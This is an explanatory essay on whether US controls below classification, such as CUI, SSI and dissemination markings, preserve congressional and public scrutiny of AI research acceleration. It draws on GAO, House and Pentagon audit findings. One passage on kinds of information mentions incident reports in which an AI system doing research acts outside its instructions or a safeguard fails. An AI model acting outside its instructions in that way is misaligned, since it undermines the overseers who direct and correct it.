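# Do information controls short of classification spare oversight of AI research acceleration?

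## Controls between public and classified, and the claim made for them

An intermediate control is a government restriction on sharing unclassified information. Officials use these controls to keep material such as personal data, police files, company secrets and airport security plans from the public without classifying it. In the United States, most of them now fall under Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), the government-wide category for unclassified information that a law, regulation or policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The argument for using these controls instead of classification is that outsiders keep some view of the material, because readers need no security clearance and people who disclose it face lighter penalties.

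That argument bears on AI research acceleration, in which AI systems speed up AI development by doing part of the research themselves. A government that collects information on how fast this is happening has to decide who else can see it. A marking below "Secret" may be an easy compromise, depending on how the markings work.

### Classification

Most of the rules on classification come from presidents' executive orders and only some from statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The order in use since December 2009 sets a fairly demanding test. Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, allowed information to become classified only if four conditions hold together:

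- An official with "original classification authority" makes the decision.
- The US government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
- The information belongs to one of eight listed subjects, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources.
- The official can reasonably expect unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

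The classification level depends on the harm expected from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The President, the Vice President, and agency heads and other officials designated by the President have the authority to classify information, and they can delegate it in writing to officials identified by name or position. People who only quote or summarise classified material don't need that authority. They copy the existing marking into the new document.

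To see classified information, a reader must also have a clearance (a finding by an agency head or designee that the reader is eligible for access), have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know the particular information.

Two of the order's eight subjects could plausibly cover AI research: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security. But the order forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, and they must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to.

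### From "For Official Use Only" to CUI

For years, agencies made up their own labels for information below the classified levels. These included "sensitive but unclassified," For Official Use Only (FOUO) and more than a hundred others, according to Steven Aftergood's *A New Policy on Controlled Unclassified Info* (2010). Many had no clear public definition, as the Center for Effective Government pointed out in *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*. Readers often could not find out what a label required or what law, if any, authorized it.

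Creating a uniform policy for controlled unclassified information (CUI) took about eight years, including the rule-making. John Fitzpatrick, then head of the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises both classification and CUI, described the history to Congress in *Testimony of John Fitzpatrick* (2014). In 2008 President Bush ordered a uniform policy for terrorism-related information only. A task force recommended a wider scheme in 2009, and in November 2010 President Obama created CUI through *Executive Order 13556* (2010) to replace what he called an "inefficient, confusing patchwork". The detailed rule, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), followed in 2016 as Part 2002 of Title 32 in the Code of Federal Regulations.

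That rule limits officials by the category of information rather than by their rank. An agency may designate information as CUI only if it falls into a category that the National Archives has listed in a public registry, and each category must rest on a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy. An agency's general powers or an official's own risk assessment are not enough. But a statute is enough even if it leaves the agency free to choose whether to withhold the information, with wording such as "may" release. The National Archives can merge overlapping categories and choose their markings, but under Obama's 2010 order it cannot reject information that has such a legal basis. The largest difference from classification at the point of designation is that no one has to describe a harm.

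CUI Specified is information whose governing authority sets its own handling rules. All other CUI is CUI Basic, which follows one uniform set of rules.

The basic test for sharing CUI is whether the recipient needs it for a "lawful government purpose", which is an activity that the US government authorises or recognises as within its own legal authority or that of a body outside the executive branch, such as a local police force. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies should permit such access and, for CUI Basic, encourage it. Recipients don't need a clearance, but somebody who wants to read a document out of curiosity, or to criticise it in print, has no obvious lawful government purpose.

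An agency can then narrow the circle with a limited dissemination control, an extra marking on top of CUI. Only the agency that designated the information may add one, and it should not do so if significant doubt remains after it has consulted its own policy. The National Archives' *CUI Registry* has the full list, of which these matter most for outside scrutiny:

| Marking | Who may receive the document |
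|---|---|
| FED ONLY | Executive-branch employees and armed forces personnel |
| FEDCON | The same people, plus contractors who need it for their contract |
| NOCON | No federal contractors, though state, local and tribal employees may have it |
| NOFORN | No foreign governments, foreign or international organisations, or non-US citizens |
| DL ONLY | Only the people and organisations on an attached list |

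A document with the last of these markings is unclassified, but it can have a shorter list of readers than many Secret documents.

### Sensitive Security Information, a control with its own statute

Sensitive Security Information (SSI) is a statutory transport-security category considerably older than CUI. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Security Information and Transportation Security* traces one of its two statutory provisions to 1974. Congress added the other in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, when it set up the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and told it to write secrecy rules. Under the current wording, which CustomsMobile reprints, the head of TSA must prohibit disclosure of security information if he or she decides that disclosing it would invade personal privacy, reveal a trade secret or confidential commercial information, or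 harm transport security.

SSI has since become a subcategory of CUI, but Fitzpatrick told Congress that SSI's own handling and sharing rules would not change. The hearing was about the "pseudo-classification" of documents through SSI.

SSI has a legal force that an ordinary CUI marking lacks. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request agency records and sue if an agency withholds them outside the Act's listed exemptions. Officials must decide whether to withhold a record based only on its content and those exemptions, regardless of any CUI marking. Congress wrote the SSI provisions to override FOIA or to fit inside it. The companion provision, in the U.S. Code's *Sensitive security information*, refers directly to FOIA's exemption for information that another statute protects.

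SSI also has a wide reach. In 2004 the Congressional Research Service described it as "born" protected, meaning that the restriction applied without an official's decision, whereas someone has to decide to classify a document. The regulation has changed since then, but the 2023 edition of *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2004), in the Code of Federal Regulations, still covers the results of transport-security research that the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Transportation has funded, directed, approved or merely recommended. The regulation has its own need-to-know test, and TSA may require a background check before giving someone access. Unclassified information can therefore be closed to people who have not been vetted. SSI gives Congress an existing model if it ever wants a strong intermediate control for AI.

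### What there is to know about AI research acceleration

Information about AI research acceleration comes in at least three kinds, and they call for different treatment.

Information about AI research acceleration includes measures of how much research AI does: the share of a laboratory's experiments or code that AI systems produce, the time they save, and the rate at which these figures rise. It also includes the methods behind the speed-up, such as training techniques and ways of dividing a research task among many AI systems, and reports of incidents in which a system doing research acts outside its instructions or a safeguard fails.

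Methods have the strongest case for secrecy, because a competitor or a hostile state could copy them. Measurements are much less useful to a rival. Knowing that AI systems do a third of a laboratory's research, for example, does not tell a rival how to achieve the same, though it may show who is ahead and so spur the rival on. A legislator deciding whether to act, however, needs measurements and incident reports far more than methods. Incident reports are a mixed case, because a report that tells outsiders about a failure can also describe a weakness that an attacker could use.

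Much of this information originates inside companies, where neither classification nor CUI controls apply automatically. Classification requires that the government own, produce or control the information. The CUI rule excludes information in a company's own systems that did not come from an agency and is not held for one. Once the company gives an agency a copy, that copy can become CUI without anyone showing a danger to national security, provided some law permits agencies to protect the information. Laws on confidential business information are the most likely to apply.

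### The case for the lighter control

At its strongest, the case for putting an intermediate control on such information, in place of classification, rests on four premises:

1. People without a clearance can still see the material.
2. Lighter penalties keep disclosure possible.
3. The control touches less information.
4. The control comes off more easily.

Official guidance supports the premise about uncleared readers. The DoD CUI Program's *Sharing CUI with Congress FAQs* lists state and tribal governments, industrial partners, allied nations and members of academia among those who may have a lawful government purpose, besides members of Congress and their staff. Most university specialists could not read an evaluation of AI research if an agency classified it, but if the agency marked it CUI instead, it could send a copy to those with a lawful government purpose. The agency should normally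 have a written agreement with the recipient, and it must use a federal computer-security standard when it sets requirements for the recipient's systems. According to the preamble to the National Archives' rule, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (Federal Register, 2016), comments on these safeguards at the proposal stage came mainly from academic and research bodies.

Everyone with access to classified information must receive training on the criminal, civil and administrative sanctions for failing to protect it. The CUI rule creates no new crime. It leaves unchanged agencies' existing disciplinary powers, any sanctions in the laws behind particular categories, and legal protections for whistleblowers. The premise that an employee who sees something alarming is more likely to speak under CUI controls than under classification rests on this difference, but it is a claim about how people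 behave under threat, which the text of a regulation cannot establish.

The premise about quantity is the weakest of the four. It holds fairly well for a single document, because the CUI rule encourages agencies to mark documents section by section so readers can tell which paragraphs are free to circulate. Even here the advantage is small, since classifiers must also mark portions. Across the government the premise looks doubtful, because a control that doesn't require officials to describe a harm can lawfully cover material that no official could classify. Agencies should lift CUI controls as soon as practicable and may do so at the request of someone who holds the document, which is a simple procedure, at least on paper.

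### Replacing classification or adding restriction

All four premises compare the intermediate control with classification, but whether the control widens or narrows access depends on what the agency would otherwise have done. Suppose an agency finishes a study of how much research AI systems do at the leading companies. If it would otherwise have classified the study as Secret, a CUI marking widens access, because an uncleared congressional aide or a university group that advises the agency can read it. If the agency would otherwise have published the study, the same marking keeps it from journalists, foreign scientists and the general public.

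The net effect of marking many documents depends on how many would otherwise have been classified and how many published. If an agency marks a hundred reports and would otherwise have classified ten and published ninety, the marking makes ten easier to see and ninety harder. The ten might matter more, but someone who defends the marking by citing only those ten leaves out most of its effect.

The wording of the CUI rule suggests that it was never mainly meant to replace classification. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the programme covers information that requires protection but "does not qualify as classified". Read literally, this lets CUI replace classification only in marginal cases, where an official doubts that a document meets the test for classification or rewrites it without its secret parts. Aftergood likewise described CUI in 2010 as covering information restricted for reasons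 other than national security. The Pentagon now gives CUI a broader role. The DoD CUI Program says that CUI also serves specific national security purposes, and that an adversary can learn something useful by combining unclassified details with other sources. This reasoning would apply to much AI research, including figures that an agency might otherwise have released.

When openness advocates praised CUI in 2010, they were comparing it with the old patchwork of agencies' own labels, and a public registry with a legal basis for every category was plainly better. Fitzpatrick's case for CUI as a force for openness rests on the same comparison. Neither settles the matter for AI research acceleration, which has no comparable patchwork to replace. The relevant alternatives there are classification, publication, and leaving a report unmarked and unpublished in an agency's files. Marking such a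 report as CUI would not change the public's legal right to request it, though it may well affect how readily an official releases it.

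## How markings spread

The effect of an intermediate control on outside scrutiny depends on how many documents officials apply it to. That number depends on office routine, specifically who may apply the marking, what grounds they need, who checks their decisions and what happens to them if they make a mistake. On nearly all of these points, an official can apply an intermediate control with less effort and personal risk than a classification.

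### Who may mark, and on what grounds

Only a limited group of officials, those with original classification authority, can decide to classify information in the first place, although many other people copy their decisions into new documents. CUI has no equivalent group. At the Pentagon, the authorised holder of a document decides whether it contains CUI when it is created, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). In practice, the holder is usually the document's writer, who may be a contractor.

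Authority to apply the labels that CUI replaced was just as broad. For *Information Sharing* (2006), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed 26 agencies about their markings for sensitive unclassified information. Of the 20 that reported who could apply them, 13 had at least one marking that any employee could use. At NASA, about 20,000 civil servants and 80,000 contract employees had the authority. A few agencies chose to restrict it. The Secret Service reserved the decision for people who could also classify information as Confidential, and the Department of Energy left its marking for sensitive nuclear information to specially trained reviewers.

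The agencies in the survey reported 56 different markings, 16 of them in a single agency. Most of the 56 had no government-wide policy on when officials should use them. Thirteen agencies used FOUO, with at least five different definitions. The Department of Energy told GAO that some of its staff still used unofficial labels, including "Protected Battery Information". The customs agency might mark a file on drug smugglers who financed terrorism FOUO, while the Drug Enforcement Administration might mark the same facts "DEA Sensitive" and require stronger protection for them. GAO's count may well be low because agencies understood the question differently. Only one, for example, listed "draft" as a marking.

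CUI fixed much of this on paper by requiring a legal basis for every category. The Pentagon also requires the first page to name the responsible office, the CUI category, any limits on dissemination and a contact. Anyone disputing a marking therefore has a specific claim to challenge, which "For Official Use Only" alone did not provide. But CUI did not reduce the number of people who decide what to mark.

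Sometimes a document gets marked without anyone deciding to mark it, because a form or database supplies the label and leaving the document unmarked takes more work. The inspector general's auditors found Army, Navy and Air Force units whose forms and databases still supplied the FOUO label years after the Pentagon had adopted CUI. One Army command stored its documents in a registry whose drop-down menu offered only "Unclassified" or FOUO. Staff in an Air Force intelligence wing could not always remove the old label from standard templates.

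The inspector general recommended a Pentagon-wide tool that would automatically fill in the correct CUI markings based on a set of criteria. The auditors were looking for missing markings, and the tool makes sense for that purpose because it would prompt people who forget. It would also make marking even easier. That could increase overdesignation, depending on details such as whether "no CUI" was an option and whether it was the default.

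Old labels can also pass into new documents. The CUI rule, as published in the online Code of Federal Regulations, requires agencies to review documents from before 14 November 2016 and re-mark any that qualify as CUI. Pentagon policy leaves old FOUO documents as they are, but an author who draws on one must mark the new document CUI "if applicable". The author therefore has to decide whether the old label had any legal basis, and a hurried author may well skip that step and carry the restriction over.

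### Categories that grow

More documents also come under a control when officials widen the category. *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014), a report by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, describes how this happened with SSI. In the 1970s the Federal Aviation Administration began with material such as hijacker profiles, baggage-screening procedures and airport security plans. It revised its rules after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, and by 1997 SSI covered anything that the agency's head determined might reveal a systemic vulnerability in aviation, explicitly including details of inspections and findings of violations. The 2004 rules added lists of critical infrastructure that state and local governments had drawn up. The regulation had 16 categories by the time of the House report.

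The FAA justified this breadth in 1997 by arguing that sophisticated criminals collect seemingly minor details to build up a picture of the whole security programme, so the whole programme needs protection. This argument is serious and sometimes right, but it has no clear limit, because almost any detail could be part of a larger picture. It also applies to inspection results and violations, which an overseer most wants to see because they are evidence of whether a regulator is doing its job.

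Congress and the public can read a wider definition when an agency publishes it, but they have much more trouble seeing how thousands of employees apply it.

### Who checks

Before the controlled unclassified information (CUI) program, few agencies seem to have checked how well their staff applied markings short of classification. In a GAO survey, 18 of the 23 agencies that reported using such markings had no policy for periodically reviewing their use, and 12 had no policy for training the staff who applied them. The president's order on classification, by contrast, already provided for classification guides and oversight of agencies' decisions.

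The CUI rule filled part of this gap. A senior official in each agency must now run a self-inspection programme, manage challenges to markings and, according to the eCFR, set up procedures for investigating misuse. The National Archives reports its findings on any misuse to the offending agency, according to the eCFR's *Misuse of CUI*. But most of the checking stays inside the agency that applied the marking.

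The procedure for challenging a CUI marking has sensible protections, but only people who already have the document can use it. An authorised holder who believes in good faith that a marking is wrong should notify the agency that sent the document, according to CustomsMobile's *Challenges to designation of information as CUI*. The holder can stay anonymous, the agency must protect challengers from retribution, and a holder who disagrees with the agency's answer can use a dispute procedure. FindLaw's *Challenges to designation of information as CUI* adds that holders should keep obeying the marking until the agency resolves the challenge. A journalist or academic who has been refused the document has the strongest reason to complain, but would have to use FOIA or the courts instead.

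Even within the Pentagon, supervision of CUI lagged behind supervision of classified information. In the annual questionnaire for 2022, the department's components (its services, commands and agencies) had to report the number and types of marking errors they had found in classified documents, but not those in CUI. The department began to record CUI marking errors only in 2023.

### What a mistake costs

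On paper, officials can be disciplined for marking too much information, whether as classified or as controlled unclassified information (CUI). Obama's 2009 classification order provides for sanctions against officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify information in breach of it. The CUI rule's definition of misuse can include marking information that does not qualify, although the rule leaves discipline to the agency.

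In practice, officials risk more by leaving a sensitive document unmarked than by marking a harmless one. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO that sensitive unclassified material it had sent to state and local partners had occasionally appeared on public websites. An official who had left such a document unmarked could expect to be questioned about it. TSA fired the air marshal Robert MacLean over a disclosure that it labelled SSI only three years afterwards. Someone who marks a harmless report will probably never hear a complaint, because the people who would have used the report may not know that it exists.

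### A model of the decision to mark

A simple model shows how much these incentives could matter. Let p be the chance, in the official's own estimate, that a document is sensitive. Let L be the cost to the official of leaving a sensitive document unmarked, and m the cost to the official of marking a harmless one. Leaving the document unmarked has an expected cost of p × L. Marking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × m. A self-interested official therefore marks when

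p × L > (1 − p) × m,

which rearranges to

p > m / (m + L).

Only the ratio of m to L matters. If a missed mark hurts the official much more than a needless one, the official will mark documents that are very probably harmless, even with no wish to hide anything.

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose L is 100 in both systems. Classification is harder to apply because it requires an official with the right authority and a harm that can be described, so let m be 10 for classification and 1 for a marking that is easy to apply. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 20% across 1,000 documents, about 100 of them are sensitive.

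| | Classification (m = 10) | Cheap marking (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sensitivity above which the official marks | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Share of documents marked | 55% | 95% |
| Sensitive documents marked, out of about 100 | 79 | almost all |
| Harmless documents marked, out of about 900 | 466 | about 850 |

Moving from classification to the marking that is easier to apply restricts about 405 more documents, of which roughly 20 are sensitive and 385 are harmless. It therefore protects more sensitive documents, but restricts about 19 harmless ones for each additional sensitive one.

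The loss of outside scrutiny also depends on how much each marking hides. Suppose classification removes 90% of the scrutiny of each document that carries it. It covers 55% of the 1,000 documents, so the total loss is 55% × 90%, or 49.5%. The easier marking covers 95% of the documents, so if it removes a share r of the scrutiny of each, the total loss is 95% × r. That is less than 49.5% only if r is below about 52%, so the easier marking must preserve at least about 48% of the scrutiny of each document to do better overall than classification.

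The 52% break-even point depends on how often documents are sensitive. With p spread between 0 and 10%, an official classifies only 9% of the documents but puts the lighter marking on 90%, and the break-even point falls to about 9%. With p spread between 0 and 100%, the official classifies 91% and puts the lighter marking on 99%, and the break-even point rises to about 83%. The lighter marking therefore harms scrutiny most among documents that are seldom sensitive, which officials would mostly have left unclassified. In AI research acceleration, aggregate measurements fit that description better than methods do.

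Three of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It treats all documents as equally valuable to outsiders, which they are not. It uses the same L for officials under both systems, although a leak of classified information may well be worse for them. And it assumes that officials weigh the consequences, when many of them forget, copy an old template or follow a supervisor's instruction. The model also leaves out officials who mark a document because it is embarrassing. They benefit from the marking itself, so the threshold could fall to zero.

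### Marking to avoid release

The House report on SSI is about officials of that kind. The oversight committee's Republican chairman, Darrell Issa, and its senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, issued it jointly. It concludes that TSA improperly designated some information as SSI to avoid releasing it. The law already prohibited using the designation to prevent embarrassment or to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error.

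The investigation began with a dispute over a slide presentation. In 2011, Jason Chaffetz, the chairman of a House subcommittee preparing a hearing on airport perimeter security, asked for information on security breaches. The Department of Homeland Security sent a presentation covering incidents from November 2001 to April 2011, and Chaffetz made parts of it public. The department's deputy general counsel then accused him of unlawfully disclosing SSI. Andrew Colsky, a former director of the TSA office that advised on SSI designations, reviewed the slides for the committee. He thought the designation might well have been improper, because the slides lacked sufficient markings and contained only cumulative figures of no value to an enemy and other information that was already public. Legislators need to know how many breaches occurred and when, and such figures reveal little about how to commit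 another.

In another case, Colsky testified, a public-interest group had requested documents about whether body scanners could store images. He said that some of the relevant material was not SSI "by any stretch of the imagination" but was embarrassing, or was something TSA did not want the other side to know. He also said that the agency's leadership put extreme pressure on staff to mark it as SSI. The allegation is serious but the evidence is rather thin, since Colsky acknowledged that he had heard much of it second-hand, though from several people he considered reliable, and had overheard some of it himself.

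The case of a checkpoint video is better documented. Several news organisations had requested footage under FOIA of Chaffetz going through airport screening. The SSI Office reviewed it in October 2009 and found no SSI in it. Lee Kair, the senior TSA official in charge of security operations, disagreed. In e-mails that the committee reproduced, TSA's chief counsel proposed a meeting about the office's decision and asked how quickly the agency could "mask the pat-down to deal with Lee's concern". Colsky replied that neither the regulation nor his office's guidance gave any reason to treat the blurred part as SSI, though he thought it worth considering whether the video revealed what the cameras in the area could do. TSA released the video with the pat-down masked.

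The e-mails show that senior officials overrode the specialists, but not why. Colsky said he did not know what Kair's concern was, so embarrassment is a reasonable inference rather than an established fact.

TSA also erred in the other direction, by releasing SSI improperly. In 2008 its public affairs office put body-scanner images on the agency's blog after the SSI Office had designated them as SSI. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked for scanner images the following year, the department withheld 2,000 of them. TSA also announced the presence of air marshals on particular flights, although its specialists regarded that information as SSI. Kip Hawley, then head of TSA, defended one such release, arguing that publicity had security benefits. He may have been right, and the regulation let him authorise disclosures, but only through a written decision, which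 the SSI Office often received late or not at all.

If the committee's account is right, this pattern seems worrying mainly because the secrecy was selective. The agency could publish sensitive material when that helped its case and withhold similar material from likely critics.

The SSI Office could not stop this. TSA moved it several times within the agency, and Colsky called it "a throwaway office". The agency made improvements during and after the investigation. It issued a new handbook in 2012, trained all its employees and set up an online system for reporting breaches. The committee still thought that political appointees could bypass the process too easily.

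### Test results and the Pentagon's figures

CUI has also led to disputes. Test results for an Army headset that overlays digital information on a soldier's view carried CUI markings, as did results for the VH-92, a helicopter built to carry the president. Legislators and taxpayers can use such results to see whether equipment works before the government buys more of it, but an adversary can also use them to find where it fails.

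Neither marking proves overdesignation. One CUI category, controlled technical information, covers data with a military or space application that is used to develop, produce, operate or test equipment. Test results for a headset or a military helicopter could easily fit that description. An official could mark them simply because they fell into the category, without making the case for harm that classification requires. A marking can therefore follow the rule and still keep the public from learning that an expensive programme is in trouble.

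The Pentagon's own figures, taken at face value, suggest that needless marking is rare. In the DoD CUI Program's *Marking Discrepancies*, components reported that 1% of the products they reviewed in 2023 were "mismarked as CUI", and 3% in 2024. Missing marks were more common, with 7% of products in 2023 and 5% in 2024 containing unmarked CUI. We would expect more needless marks and fewer missing ones if officials were marking almost everything to protect themselves, as the model predicts for a control that is easy to apply.

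Defenders of CUI can add that officials overuse classification too, and the model supports this. Even though classification is more burdensome than CUI marking, about 85% of the documents that the official classifies in the example are harmless. If officials fear a leak of classified information ten times as much, so that L is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for classification drops to 1.0%, the same as for CUI. Classification then loses its advantage in the example, and the control that hides less of each document is better. Which system spreads further is therefore an empirical question.

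### Whether anyone has measured overdesignation

None of these bodies measured an overdesignation rate. That would require independent reviewers to take a random sample of marked documents, compare each one with the rule for its category, and check whether any limit on its readers was tighter than necessary.

GAO examined agencies' policies but did not sample their documents. Its survey shows that the conditions for overdesignation were widespread in 2006, before CUI existed, but does not estimate how often it happened. The House committee looked closely at a few disputes in one agency, using interviews with current and former staff and internal e-mails. That evidence can establish that abuse occurred but not how common it was, particularly as the committee set out to find problems after a dispute with the department.

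The Pentagon inspector general examined a 2023 sample of 300 documents, drawn from material that Pentagon components had already identified as controlled unclassified information (CUI). The auditors checked for missing markings, not unnecessary ones.

The figures from the DoD CUI Program come closest. They rest on 48,621 documents in 2023 and 26,033 in 2024, far more than anyone else reviewed. Yet the components assessed their own work, and a reviewer who shares a colleague's broad idea of what counts as CUI will pass a needless marking as correct. The percentages also appear to be shares of all the documents reviewed, including unmarked ones. If only a fifth of the 2024 documents carried a CUI marking, 3% of the total would be 15% of the marked ones. The published table does not give the number of marked documents, so readers cannot calculate the rate among marked documents.

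These figures also provide little evidence about excessive limits on who may read a properly marked document. The table covers only one such limit, the bar on foreign readers, which components judged inappropriate in 0.2% of cases in 2023 and 0.1% in 2024. The DoD Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2026) warned that marking problems were more pervasive than the components' own numbers suggested, and that staff may have been choosing restrictive limits by default.

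## What Congress and its auditors can see and publish

Members of Congress, their staff and official auditors have a stronger claim to see an agency's documents than most other outsiders. If an intermediate control gets in their way, it probably gets in everyone else's too. It can do so in three ways:

- They never receive the document.
- They receive it but cannot pass it on, for example to a university specialist who could tell them whether its figures make sense.
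- They receive it but cannot publish from it, so voters and journalists don't learn what it contains.

Even if people without a clearance can see the material, they may not be allowed to share or publish it. A committee that has a full report still loses much of its influence if it cannot quote from the report at a public hearing.

### How a default marking shuts out Congress

Members of Congress and their staff normally qualify to receive CUI, but a limited dissemination control can exclude them. Two such controls, FED ONLY and FEDCON, implicitly exclude Congress because they restrict documents to the executive branch, the armed forces and, for FEDCON, certain contractors.

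An official can therefore keep a report from Congress without meaning to. Suppose a programme office writes a report on delays to a new radar. The Pentagon requires a "designation indicator block" on the first page, with a line for any dissemination control. The writer knows the report is not for the public but is unsure what to enter, and chooses FEDCON because it seems to describe everyone who works on the radar. A year later, a congressional committee asks another command for its copy. The officer there reads the marking and refuses, or sends the committee to the programme office. The committee may still get the report, but only after someone notices and corrects the mistake.

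The best evidence of such defaults is in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026), the January 2026 advisory that warned about them. The inspector general's staff had gathered more than 100 sensitive but unclassified documents during four earlier evaluations, all of which concerned military aid to Ukraine. They counted recurring documents as one type and found 40 types that came from the same originator and supported the same operation:

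- 28 types had no designation block or still carried the old FOUO mark.
- 12 types had a block, and every one of the 12 also had a dissemination limit.
- 8 of the 12 had FEDCON or FED ONLY, so by definition Congress could not receive them.

These numbers do not measure how often the Pentagon as a whole excludes Congress, because an originator that reuses its templates may have copied one choice many times, and officials who handle wartime arms deliveries have better reasons for caution than most. But the inspector general found no type with a block open to everyone with a lawful government purpose, which is supposed to be the normal case.

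Pentagon guidance made the mistake easy. An FAQ on the department's CUI website suggested that staff could share FEDCON and FED ONLY documents with Congress, but definitions elsewhere on the site ruled this out. The mandatory training course listed "None" as the first option for the dissemination line but did not explain when to choose it, and one of its examples used "N/A" instead. The marking guide that went with the course left out "None". According to that guide, anyone with a lawful government purpose may have a document that carries no limit. Yet the department's error statistics counted a missing limit as a discrepancy, so they could include cases where an official had a good reason to leave the line blank.

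The Pentagon agreed to make "None" the default and to have staff use the limits only by exception. By the time the DoD Office of Inspector General published the advisory, the department had corrected its website but still had to revise the main CUI instruction, the marking guide and the training course. The new default should help, because a document would then stay open to Congress unless staff chose to limit it. But none of the recommendations dealt with documents that already carry a limit, so those will stay closed until someone reviews them.

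A missing block causes a different problem, because the official who holds the document cannot see which office restricted it, on what ground, or whom to ask about sharing it. A cautious official may refuse to share it, even though the rules allow anyone with a lawful government purpose to have a document without a stated limit. The DoD Inspector General found no block on 145 of the 300 documents (48%) in its 2023 audit. An Army logistics command, a Navy carrier group and an Air Force intelligence wing accounted for 110 of the 145, while two other offices had two each.

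In the department's own reviews, 9% of documents lacked a block in 2023 and 11% in 2024. The auditors chose their sample without statistical methods, so their 48% is not a reliable rate for the whole department. Still, a gap this wide is another reason to doubt the department's low rate of needless marking.

### Whether Congress counts as a recipient

The Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the 2023 audit partly out of concern that Pentagon units were restricting who could read documents without a legitimate reason. The auditors found that officials contradicted their own rules on whether the FED ONLY and FEDCON markings apply to Congress.

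The CUI registries of the National Archives and the Pentagon both used the definitions that leave out Congress. But a National Archives official told the auditors that nobody had intended the limits to keep documents from Congress or impede its oversight. A separate Pentagon instruction covers technical documents, which carry "distribution statements" instead of the CUI limits. Two of these statements correspond to FED ONLY and FEDCON, and the instruction forbids units from using any distribution statement as authority to deny information to Congress.

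The Pentagon's intelligence and security office told the DoD Inspector General that it would ask the National Archives to confirm that the two limits do not prevent sharing between branches of government. The inspector general considered this only a partial answer because staff would still not know when to use the limits. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office wanted to go further and delete the restriction to the executive branch.

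Nobody in this exchange argued that the limits should shut out Congress, but the Pentagon's definitions still excluded it when the inspector general's staff checked them again in September 2025. Seven of the audit's eight recommendations to the intelligence and security office were still open in January 2026.

Congress keeps its legal powers despite the excluding definitions. Committees can demand documents, and some statutes require particular officials to answer those demands. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, for example, the head of the weapons-testing office must comply with any committee's request for information about operational tests. But a committee can request only documents it knows about, and a FED ONLY marking can keep it from learning of a report that an official would otherwise have sent unprompted.

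### The Pentagon's weapons-testing reports

That testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has had the longest public dispute over CUI. Congress created it in 1983 to find out whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions, and the director reports to Congress every year. For decades the office published an unclassified report and could use a classified annex for details that would help an enemy.

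For fiscal year 2021, the Pentagon's operational test office added a third edition of its annual report, marked controlled unclassified information (CUI). Raymond O'Toole, then the office's acting head, said he wanted Congress and the defence secretary to have details that should not reach adversaries, according to Air Force Times. As with any CUI marking, the effect on access depended on whether the office would otherwise have classified those details or published them.

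In many cases the alternative was clearly publication. House Oversight Democrats (2022) wrote to the defence secretary that February with examples of what had vanished from the public edition:

- a basic description of the F-35 fighter and its intended use, which the two previous reports had included
- details of how an engine shortage affected the F-35 fleet, although officials had testified about the shortage in public
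- measures of the F-35's availability and reliability
- performance data on two helicopters, similar to data in the previous year's report
- the names of the companies supplying a type of rifle ammunition, which the office had also published the year before.

The four members who signed the letter asked which authority had marked the information on each weapon and why. O'Toole had said that the armed services, which buy and operate the weapons, decided what counted as CUI. The testing office, which Congress had set up to judge weapons independently, therefore needed the services' permission to publish its judgments.

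Twelve advocacy groups from across the political spectrum also objected. In *Coalition Calls for Transparency in DOT&E's Annual Weapons Testing Report*, published by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), they counted 22 major programmes with information missing from the public edition and pointed out that the office already had a classified annex for sensitive details. The annex is a good argument against much of the CUI edition, because officials could classify any detail that would really help an enemy and had a weak case for removing a detail if they could not describe such harm. The risk that an enemy could combine small details might justify some of the removals, but hardly the removal of a description the office had already published twice.

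POGO later obtained and published the CUI edition, so readers could compare the two. According to Air Force Times, the public edition omitted how many F-35s were ready for missions and which versions performed better. It disclosed deficiencies that needed software changes, but only the CUI edition showed that they were in communication and navigation, cybersecurity and targeting. An adversary would want to know where those weaknesses were, so officials had a reasonable case for restricting that detail. The readiness figures are more like measurements of AI research acceleration, which legislators need and rivals can do little with. However, readiness figures also have a military value that research measurements mostly lack.

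Congress received the full text throughout this episode but could no longer use it in public. A member who wanted to press the Pentagon on readiness could read the figures but not safely repeat them, and constituents could not see whether the member had ignored them.

In December 2022 Congress amended a 1994 requirement that the director send it an unclassified version of the report whenever the report was classified. A CUI document is unclassified, so a version with restricted readership could have satisfied the original rule. As of January 2026, the amended U.S. Code also covers reports in "controlled unclassified form" and requires a version that needs no safeguarding or dissemination controls. Other laws on public reporting may have the gap the original rule had if their drafters were thinking only of classification. The amendment does not specify how much the unrestricted version must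 contain, so a director could comply with a very thin one.

In January 2023 the Pentagon promised that the next report would be fully public and more like the edition for fiscal year 2020. Dan Grazier, the POGO analyst who had obtained the CUI edition, welcomed this but warned that the new report might still lack crucial details.

### The removal of 25 years of reports

On 30 July 2026 the testing office went much further. Its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into a profile of American weaknesses. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check. The card is not a security clearance, but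 requiring it removes the main advantage that defenders claim for unclassified controls, because outsiders must now pass vetting that most of them cannot apply for.

Officials had briefly removed the reports once before, after the attacks of September 2001, but still gave printed copies to news organisations.

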